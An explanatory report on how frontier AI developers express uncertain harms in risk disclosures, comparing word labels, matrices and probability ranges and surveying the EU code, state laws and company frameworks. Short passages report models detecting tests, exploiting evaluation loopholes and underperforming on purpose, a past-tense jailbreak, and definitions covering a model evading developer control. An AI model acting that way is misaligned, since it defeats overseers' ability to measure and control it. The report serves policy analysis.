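# Quantifying uncertain harms in frontier AI risk disclosures: when is a qualitative description enough?

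## What frontier AI risk disclosures are, and the forms an estimate can take

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In a risk disclosure, a developer of these models tells regulators, investors or the public what harm they might cause and how it knows. Some of these harms, such as fraud with AI-generated text and voices, already happen daily. Others have never happened, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help, or a model sabotaging the company that runs it. For harms that have never happened, a developer has few or no cases to count, so it has to choose among a number, a partial estimate such as an upper limit, and a description in words.

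### The documents and their readers

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company commits to added safeguards, and nine named conditions under which they would halt a release. Staff use the framework to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards, and outsiders use it to hold the company to its commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one.

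A developer publishes a system card, or model card, with a particular model. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists the card's contents as the model's capabilities, limitations, training data and safety considerations, and its readers as users, regulators and external researchers. A hospital might use the card to decide whether to let the model near patient records, and a researcher might use it to decide which of the developer's tests to repeat.

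*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a model report must contain for developers that use the code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, reads the report to judge whether the developer has met its duties. The developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, so few companies have to write a report.

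A periodic risk report covers a company's models as of a given date. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic produces one every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated officer use it to decide whether development and deployment can continue, and the company publishes a redacted version.

Severity has no single unit, so a drafter has to decide who the reader is before choosing the form of an estimate. Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus was written for investors deciding whether to buy. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. The prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also picks out. But several of the passages quoted by Boston 25 News end with damage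 to Anthropic's business, since that is what a shareholder stands to lose. A regulator would want the same event measured in lives, or in euros of damage to the public.

### One harm in five forms

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of risk from safety engineering, which has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A risk scenario is a specified chain of events from a model's capability or behaviour to a harm. In an invented example, a criminal group of moderate technical skill uses a model, within twelve months of its release, to break into the control systems of a regional electricity distributor and cut off the power for more than a day. The table gives five ways to write this down, all with invented figures.

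| Form | How a developer might write it |
|---|---|
| Plain description | "A criminal group of moderate skill could use the model to cut off a region's power for a day or more. We think this unlikely in the first year. In our tests the model found weaknesses in control software but rarely exploited them without expert help. Hospitals would fall back on generators, and some people could die." |
| Defined label | "Cyber: High. High means that the model gives a group of moderate skill meaningful help towards an attack on critical infrastructure." |
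| Risk matrix cell | "Likelihood 3 of 5 (1% to 5% in twelve months). Impact 3 of 5 (€10 million to €100 million in damage)." |
| Range | "Probability 0.5% to 8% in twelve months. Damage, if it happens, €10 million to €160 million. Both are 90% ranges." |
| Probability distribution | "Probability: median 2%. Damage, if it happens: median €40 million. Both are lognormal, with the same 90% ranges." |

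The plain description and the label are qualitative because they give no numerical value for likelihood or severity. The matrix cell is semi-quantitative because the steps on the matrix's axes stand for numerical ranges. A matrix with only words such as "unlikely" and "high" on its axes would be qualitative. The range and the distribution are quantitative. The EU code accepts all three kinds of estimate.

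Of the five, only the plain description explains how the harm would happen and why the developer doesn't expect it to. Its weakness is the word "unlikely", which one reader may take to mean one in five and another one in a thousand.

Labels are common in safety frameworks. Microsoft, for example, grades models from low to critical, and METR quotes Microsoft's reason for using qualitative thresholds, which is that they leave flexibility while the understanding of frontier risk is still "nascent and evolving". These labels usually describe the model's uplift, meaning how much its help increases what a person can do. The "High" in the table gives some information about the model's ability, but none about how many criminal groups would try or how often they would succeed.

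Readers can use a matrix to compare unlike threats. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues give as an example, places pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid. But a matrix is coarse. Expected losses within the invented cell range from €100,000 (1% of €10 million) to €5 million (5% of €100 million), a fiftyfold difference.

The range in the table also extends beyond that cell, since 0.5% falls in the likelihood band below and 8% in the band above. A drafter who ticks "3 of 5" leaves out part of the uncertainty without saying so. When a disclosure gives a range, readers need to know what the limits mean. A 90% range leaves a one-in-ten chance that the true value lies outside it, while an outer limit is a much stronger claim.

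A distribution also shows how likely values are between and beyond the limits. A lognormal distribution has a long tail of high values, which pulls its mean above its median. Here σ = ln(160/40)/1.645 ≈ 0.84, so the mean is exp(σ²/2), or about 1.43, times the median. That gives a mean probability of 2.9% and a mean damage of €57 million. If the two are independent, the expected loss is about €1.6 million, twice the €0.8 million obtained by multiplying the medians. The distribution also implies that damage would exceed €100 million in about 14% of such attacks, so the chance of an attack that bad within the year is about 0.4%, or one in 250. These figures depend on the lognormal shape, which the drafter chose. A fatter tail would make an attack that bad more likely, and for harms without a record, no data exist to settle which tail is right.

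### Why the data fall short

An event's base rate is how often it has happened in comparable past cases. An insurer can price fire cover from thousands of past house fires, but an AI-enabled catastrophe has no base rate. Touzet and colleagues count this lack of history among the main sources of uncertainty about AI. They also cite a source specific to AI, which is how models are made. A model comes out of an optimisation over billions of parameters and isn't designed from parts its developers understand, as an aircraft is, so they have no blueprint from which to calculate a failure rate.

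Data can also be thin for harms that fall short of catastrophe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, found that scams, blackmail and non-consensual imagery made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

Developers, by contrast, have plenty of test results, but it is hard to infer harms from them, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are supposed to measure. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Good scores also fail to predict how a model behaves in use. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories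 or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot think of everything in advance; researchers got past safety training, for example, by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

Even a perfect test would leave most of the scenario unknown. Touzet and colleagues note that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. Suppose the invented model solves 70% of a set of hacking exercises. To estimate the risk of a power cut, the developer also needs to know things it cannot learn by testing the model: how many groups would attempt an attack, whether they would choose this distributor, whether its staff would notice the intrusion, and how long engineers would need to restore supply.

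What the developer learns goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Much of the recent improvement comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, so an existing model can also become more capable than its test results show. The EU code by Samwald and colleagues therefore requires a new model report when a change in tools or computing power materially alters what the model can do, and normally at least every six months for a company's most capable models.

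Finally, the model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, and that models in experiments have sometimes scored below their real ability. Because loopholes inflate scores and underperformance lowers them, the developer may not know whether a score is too high or too low. The reviewers conclude that developers cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

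That verdict rules out a guarantee but still allows an estimate with wide limits. It also did not stop companies from acting on qualitative findings. In 2025, several of them released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

### Randomness and ignorance, likelihood and confidence

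Uncertainty about the power cut has two sources. The first is chance, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. Even someone who knew everything about the model and the criminals could not say whether a tired engineer will click on the wrong link in March. The second is lack of knowledge, for example about whether the model can exploit control software at all. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and Touzet and colleagues judge that most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is of this kind.

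The same figure can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Two developers, Alpha and Beta, might each report a 2% chance of harm from an attack. Alpha has studied the attack closely and believes that the outcome now depends on luck. Beta thinks the chance is 0.1% if the model cannot do a hard step in the attack and 3.9% if it can, but has no idea which, so it reports the average. More testing would hardly change Alpha's figure, but it would move Beta's close to 0.1% or 3.9%, which might call for quite different safeguards. A reader deciding whether to demand more tests therefore needs to know how each developer arrived at 2%.

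Likelihood and confidence are also distinct. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. "Unlikely" has stronger support after three independent teams have spent months attacking the model than after an afternoon of multiple-choice questions, and a drafter can mark the weaker case by writing "unlikely, with low confidence". Readers easily mistake low confidence for low likelihood. The sentence "we have no evidence that the model can do this" encourages that mistake, because a developer could truthfully write it after a thorough search or without having looked at all. A wide range conveys only some of the drafter's low confidence, because if the model may have held back in the tests behind the estimate, the limits of the range are also in doubt.

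### Marginal and total risk

A developer also has to say whether it is estimating total or marginal risk. Total risk is the chance of the harm with the model in the world. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the risk that would exist without it, so its size depends on the baseline, and companies choose different baselines. In the framework that METR quotes, OpenAI measured help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured harm against a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the phrase "marginal risk analysis" for a comparison with the risks that other developers' AI systems unavoidably pose.

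In the invented scenario, suppose the yearly chance of the power cut was 0.5% with the tools of 2021, is 1.6% now that rival models are on sale, and becomes 2% once this model joins them. The marginal risk is 1.5 percentage points measured against the 2021 baseline and 0.4 measured against the rivals' baseline. Both figures are correct, but if every developer uses the rivals' baseline, each can report a small increase while the total risk keeps rising. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is limited. If a disclosure gives only a marginal figure and no baseline, readers can't work out either the absolute risk or the company's contribution to it.

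### Four reasons for giving no number

A developer that gives no number may have any of four reasons, and a reviewer would check each of them differently.

It may be that nobody can estimate the harm. The scenario may depend on a behaviour that no one has observed or knows how to test for, so specialists' guesses would range from negligible to near certain. Samwald and colleagues recognise systemic risks for which scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment", but they still ask for an estimate of probability and severity, in words if necessary. The claim that nobody can estimate a harm applies to competitors too, so a competitor's published estimate of the same harm would be strong evidence against it.

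Some estimates are possible but expensive. A trial that compares novices with and without the model's help may take months of laboratory time, and the developer may reasonably think that no likely result would change its safeguards. The EU code makes some allowance for this, since the detail of an assessment should be proportionate to the risk and smaller companies may report less detail. But a developer that skips a trial for this reason is judging that the answer isn't worth the money, which is harder to justify when the potential harm is more severe. Developers also have an obvious temptation to describe an expensive estimate as impossible.

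A developer may also have a number but believe that it would mislead readers. Readers could mistake the 70% score on hacking exercises for a 70% chance of an attack, or repeat the 2% median in headlines without its range. This concern is often a reason to present the estimate in a different form, such as a range with a sentence on what it leaves out. A reviewer could also test whether the figure misleads by showing it to some readers and asking what they think it means.

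The remaining reason is that publication would do harm. If a developer published the model's success rate at every step of an attack, a criminal group would learn where it needs to hire an expert. Anthropic's grounds for redacting a risk report include public safety and intellectual property; in the second case, the harm would fall on the company. Neither is a reason to avoid calculating the figure. A developer under the EU code must give the AI Office its model report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, so the office can still check a number that is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish.

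## What laws and company commitments ask developers to state

A drafter choosing how to express an estimate will want to know whether each law or framework requires a probability, a severity, or an explanation for not giving a number, and whether a description in words is enough. The main instruments are the EU's code of practice, the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the companies' own safety frameworks. None of them requires a numerical probability of harm. Several contain severity figures, but these mostly define which harms count, so a developer can comply without estimating how many people a given scenario would kill.

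### The EU code of practice

The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code still matters to companies that don't sign it, because it informs the Commission's view of their alternative measures, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI. Even for signatories, adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

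The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

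Measure 3.4 of the code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they have identified. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and signatories may express it as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. Samwald and colleagues give three examples: a single word such as "moderate" or "critical"; a matrix of words, with "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact; and a matrix with a percentage range for probability and a range of damage in euros.

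The single word is a strange example of an estimate that is supposed to cover both probability and severity. A developer that rates the invented power cut "moderate" might mean a 2% chance of €40 million in damage or a 0.02% chance of €4 billion. Both have the same expected loss, and the reader can't tell which one the developer means. A careful drafter would give a separate word for each factor, though the code seems to accept one word for both.

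The same measure requires methods that are at least state of the art, which could narrow the choice over time. If most developers published probability ranges for biological attacks, a company that still answered "moderate" would find it harder to argue that its methods were state of the art. The code's recitals allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, so a short verbal assessment should remain acceptable for a model that plainly can't do the dangerous task.

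Nothing in the code obliges a developer to explain why it chose words. The developer does have to justify the estimate it gives. Its Model Report must contain:

- the estimates themselves and a justification for them
- the results of the risk modelling
- explanations of uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems
- all test results relevant to understanding the risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
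- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Numbers would help a good deal with the last item. For the power cut, a developer could write "possible without our safeguards, unlikely with them" or "6% without, 2% with". The AI Office would learn from the second version that the developer is relying on its safeguards to remove two-thirds of the risk, and could ask whether they are that good.

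Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that much of what matters in such a report stays hidden. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she argues that nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. Choosing a word over a number is another such decision. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

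Her claim is a little too strong for signatories. Under Measure 10.1, they record the key decisions in their risk assessments, and their reasons for choosing a method if they rely on it to show adherence. They have to give the AI Office this record only if it asks, and they don't have to publish it. The freedom to choose a method also makes reports harder to compare. GovAI identifies this problem for biological risks, where developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

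### Measurable tiers and forecasts in the EU code

Measure 4.1, which covers deciding whether a risk is acceptable, gives signatories less freedom to use qualitative descriptions. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level. They may use other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk, but not for the risks the code specifically names.

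The company must then apply a safety margin to account for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that users get around the safeguards. The code lists the accuracy of similar past assessments as one consideration, so a developer that has underestimated its models before should allow for doing so again.

Suppose the developer in the power-cut example sets a tier that starts when a model solves 80% of its hacking exercises, and the current model solves 70%. The developer's past tests have understated ability by about 5 percentage points, and its engineers expect new tools to add 8 more before the next assessment. With a margin of 13 points, the developer has to treat the model as if it scored 83% and apply the safeguards for that tier. These figures are invented, and none of them is a probability of harm.

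The developer also has to justify the 80%. The code requires it to explain how using the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable, which means connecting a test score to deaths or damage. This explanation can be qualitative. Developers may build risk estimates into the tiers, but they don't have to, and specialists disagree about whether they should.

This reasoning might first appear in the company's safety framework, which signatories must send to the AI Office without redactions. The framework must describe at a high level how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. In notes to a sample framework, METR (2025) interprets this as covering everything from identifying risks to securing the model, which would include the method of estimation. If that reading is right, a company should decide how it will estimate probability and severity before it sees a particular model's results,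 which would make it harder to switch to a qualitative description if the numbers turn out badly.

Measure 1.1 comes closest to requiring a number. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate in its framework when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company might write that it expects to cross its next cyber tier between March and December 2027, with 80% confidence, assuming that its computing budget grows as planned. This estimate forecasts capability and doesn't indicate how often anyone would be harmed.

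Companies may draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates that they produce together. An average of several forecasts is often more accurate than a typical single one, and a company that cites a joint forecast reveals less about its own plans. But pooling could hide an outlier, such as one company that expects to cross the tier a year before the rest. The signatories' taskforce discussed aggregate forecasts in March 2026. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, it returned to the safety chapter and to systemic risk management, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

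The public receives much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove material that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report needs only a high-level description of the results. A company could therefore comply by giving the AI Office a full probability distribution for the power cut and publishing the word "moderate".

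### What counts as catastrophic in California

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers a narrower set of harms than the EU code. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

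- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law's figures for deaths and damage determine which scenarios qualify, but the developer doesn't have to report whether a qualifying scenario would kill 60 people or six million. The law sets no numerical threshold for probability, since it attaches no percentage to "foreseeable" or "material".

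Under the earlier lognormal distribution for the invented power cut, roughly one such attack in 10,000 would cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The mean chance of an attack is 2.9%, so the chance of damage that large is a few in a million each year, and the drafter must decide whether a risk of that size is material. The scenario could meet the definition more easily through casualties, if hospital generators failed and more than 50 patients died or were seriously injured. But because a criminal group directs the attack, it would still fall outside the definition unless the model did its part without meaningful human oversight. A developer might properly leave the power cut out of its Californian report and analyse it at length in Europe. There, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence among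 the risks that developers must address, and the Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths.

California's definition also fixes part of the baseline for marginal risk. It excludes information that a model provides if it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broad, general-purpose model. A developer can therefore discount information that a novice could find in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't settle the baseline for a model that carries out the power-cut attack itself, but the same reasoning would favour comparing that model with the tools of 2021 rather than with rival models.

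### What the Californian report must contain

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may publish these summaries in a system card. The law sets no standard form for the results, although the legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Either a summary in words or a statement that the model stayed below a threshold the developer defined is enough.

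The duty to be truthful limits wording more. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A vague word would not be safer than a number if the company's own staff had put the chance of an attack at 30% and the published report called it "unlikely", though lawyers may prefer vague words because they are harder to prove false. An honest range with its assumptions stated ought to fit the exemption better than an adjective chosen for its vagueness.

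A developer may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If a company redacts a probability from a published assessment, readers should therefore learn that something is missing and why.

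The rule requires a developer to explain why it deleted a 2% risk estimate from the document, but not why it never made one. A developer that wants to avoid awkward questions is therefore better off not calculating the number. Because the law requires only summaries, a company could also argue that leaving a figure out of a summary is not a redaction.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so publication can't be the reason for leaving out a number, but California doesn't require one even in a confidential summary.

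### New York and Illinois

New York's lawmakers repealed their first text and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which closely follows California's law. The first text set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended act adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the threshold at 50. The amendment also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

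The main difference for a drafter is who can change the requirements. New York's act provides for an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which receives summaries of internal-use assessments on the same three-month schedule as in California. The office may adopt rules to implement the act, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance publisher IRMI. It might use that power to specify how developers should express their results, without waiting for the legislature, although the act does not require it to.

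The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same threshold of more than 50 people. Large developers must summarise the same four things as in California, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

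Audits could expose a company that departs from its own method, but they are less likely to produce numerical risk estimates. If a framework promises only to assess whether the model gives "meaningful help" to attackers, an auditor can check that staff made the assessment and followed the stated procedure, but there is no promised probability to check. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three states' rules, which leave developers free to describe risk in numbers or words, to act as a national standard in practice because developers release their models across the country.

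### How companies define severe harm

Like the state laws, some of the companies' frameworks give figures for the severity of harm, but none gives a figure for its probability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of catastrophe and counted only harm that would not have occurred without the model.

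Meta and Google DeepMind describe severe harm qualitatively. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 defines catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, and lists scenarios such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Its highest threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. Because this is a test of causation, a model could meet it even if almost nobody would attempt the attack. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 sets one threshold at help with weapons that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines severity with likelihood, but the threshold includes no figure for either.

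The pattern may exist partly because a company, like a legislature, can choose a severity figure without evidence, while a probability is a claim about the world that someone could later show to be wrong.

Severity thresholds also differ widely. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California law but would fall short of severe harm as OpenAI defined it. OpenAI can't rely on its own threshold in California, because Senate Bill 53 requires a framework that addresses catastrophic risk as the law defines it. When disclosures use "severe" or "catastrophic" without defining them, readers may be comparing harms that differ a hundredfold in size.

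California's law also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a voluntary pledge to estimate the probability of each risk scenario becomes a legal duty for as long as it stands. The developer can withdraw the pledge, but it must then publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. These rules may lead cautious companies to promise less, but they also give readers a public explanation when a company drops a method it had pledged to use.

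### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Must the developer state a probability? | Must it state a severity? | Are words enough? | Must it explain a missing number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: Model Report to the AI Office | Yes, in any adequate form | Yes, in any adequate form | Yes for the estimate; tiers must be measurable | No, but it must justify the estimate and supply its reasons for relying on a method if asked |
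| EU code: public summary | No, only a high-level description of results | No | Yes | No |
| California, SB 53 | No, only a summary of results | No; the law covers harm to more than 50 people or above $1 billion | Yes | Only if it redacts the number |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, though the state's office may adopt rules | No; same definition as California | Yes | No duty for an estimate it never made |
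| Illinois, SB 315 | No, only a summary of results | No; same threshold of more than 50 people | Yes | No duty for an estimate it never made |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | No | No; severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | No | No; "severe scale" in words | Yes | No |
| Meta's framework (February 2025) | No | No; catastrophic outcomes in words | Yes | No |

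## The arguments for and against putting numbers on uncertain harms

None of the laws and company frameworks described so far requires developers to state a numerical probability of harm, and specialists disagree about whether any should. They dispute whether anyone can estimate such probabilities well enough to use them, and who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers now make that decision largely by themselves.

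### The calls for numbers

Supporters of numbers often point to aviation. The US regulator requires that failures bad enough to prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the nonprofit SaferAI, noted that no AI developer had set such a limit. Developers still accept some level of risk when they choose their safeguards, but most outsiders can't tell what that level is.

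Campos and colleagues want each developer to state a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. In the long term, the tolerance would put numbers on both probability and severity. For now, they would accept a numerical limit on the probability of a scenario described in words, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer would then use a risk model to work out two measurable thresholds, one for the AI's performance on dangerous tasks and one for the effectiveness of the safeguards. If the AI reached the first threshold and the safeguards fell short of the second, development would stop until the safeguards improved.

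A developer could compare the invented power cut with such a limit. Its mean probability was 2.9% a year, well under 10%. But suppose the developer has identified five different attacks on infrastructure, each with the same 2.9% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.971⁵, or about 14%, which exceeds the limit. The developer could not have worked this out if it had only labelled each attack "unlikely".

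Numbers also make disagreement visible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The concerned participants, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%. Both groups could have agreed that the risk was "real but uncertain" without discovering that their estimates differed by a factor of more than 100.

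People can also check a number later. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI systems outpaced most of the panel's near-term expectations. Catastrophe forecasts are much harder to check. If a developer correctly gave each of twenty independent harms a 2% chance for the coming year, there would still be a 67% chance that none of them happened. A rival that had said 0.2% would then look just as accurate. Developers could make their judgement easier to test by forecasting the steps towards a harm, such as the share of novices who will complete a laboratory task with the model's help.

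In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark told reporters that companies building superintelligence should calculate the probability that they will lose control of it, because "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He calls this probability the Compton constant. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) traces the name to an apocryphal story in which the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after he and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark wants several companies to agree on a standard method, which he thinks would create political pressure for safeguards. He calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity.

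Some critics of the AI safety movement make a different argument for limits. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, define a risk threshold as the level of risk that a society or individual is willing to withstand. They argue that, without such thresholds, AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk and weakened the standards for military systems. They also object to risk tolerances built on speculative existential risks, so they would probably object to a Compton constant calculated by the companies themselves. They want AI in defence systems to meet the established thresholds that apply to other safety-critical systems.

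### Setting limits on risk and deciding by capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take a middle position in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

They favour risk thresholds partly because a company that looks only at capability can misjudge the risk. A model may have an alarming ability that few people would misuse or that existing defences would defeat. Risk thresholds also let a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, such as a limit on expected deaths, and spend its safety budget accordingly. Setting the limit in advance prevents the company from deciding after a bad result that the risk was acceptable.

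Koessler and colleagues advise against basing decisions directly on risk thresholds, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. There have been few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is also hard, even in older industries. One comparison cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

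To apply the method to the power cut, the developer would decide that no model of its own may add more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of the attack, measured against a world with rival models. Specialists judge that the current model, which solves 70% of the hacking exercises, adds 0.4 points, and that one solving 80% would add about 1. The developer therefore sets its capability threshold at 80%. Staff then base release decisions mainly on the test score, which they can measure, and return to the risk estimate when they review the threshold.

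If the specialists were wrong by a factor of two, the threshold would be in the wrong place, however precise the test score was. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that a risk threshold should inform but not determine the choice of capability threshold. They would also let companies consult risk thresholds directly. A company that crossed one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

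Since 2024 the argument has moved towards how much of this reasoning a company must make explicit. The EU code has a similar structure, requiring developers to connect measurable capability tiers to acceptable risk, but it lets them do so in words. Campos and colleagues want a stricter link, with developers publishing their risk tolerance and calculating the thresholds from it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or set out a process for estimating it. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including risks that nobody has identified, and would accept a guess as long as the company updates it.

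Koessler and colleagues would place the least trust in numerical guesses about unidentified risks. But if a developer adopted their proposal and published only the 80% threshold, readers could not see the judgement behind it. A reviewer could dispute that judgement if the disclosure also gave the 1-point limit and the specialists' estimates.

### The case that nobody can justify the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability estimate in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

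One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Car insurers' estimates might differ by 20% depending on which drivers they compare, but for human extinction there are no past cases similar enough to count. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps much in estimating whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

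A forecaster could also calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can extrapolate to asteroid impacts nobody has seen because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. Compton and his colleagues likewise worked from nuclear physics. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments and companies do, and no theory predicts either as reliably.

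That leaves expert judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median estimate among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

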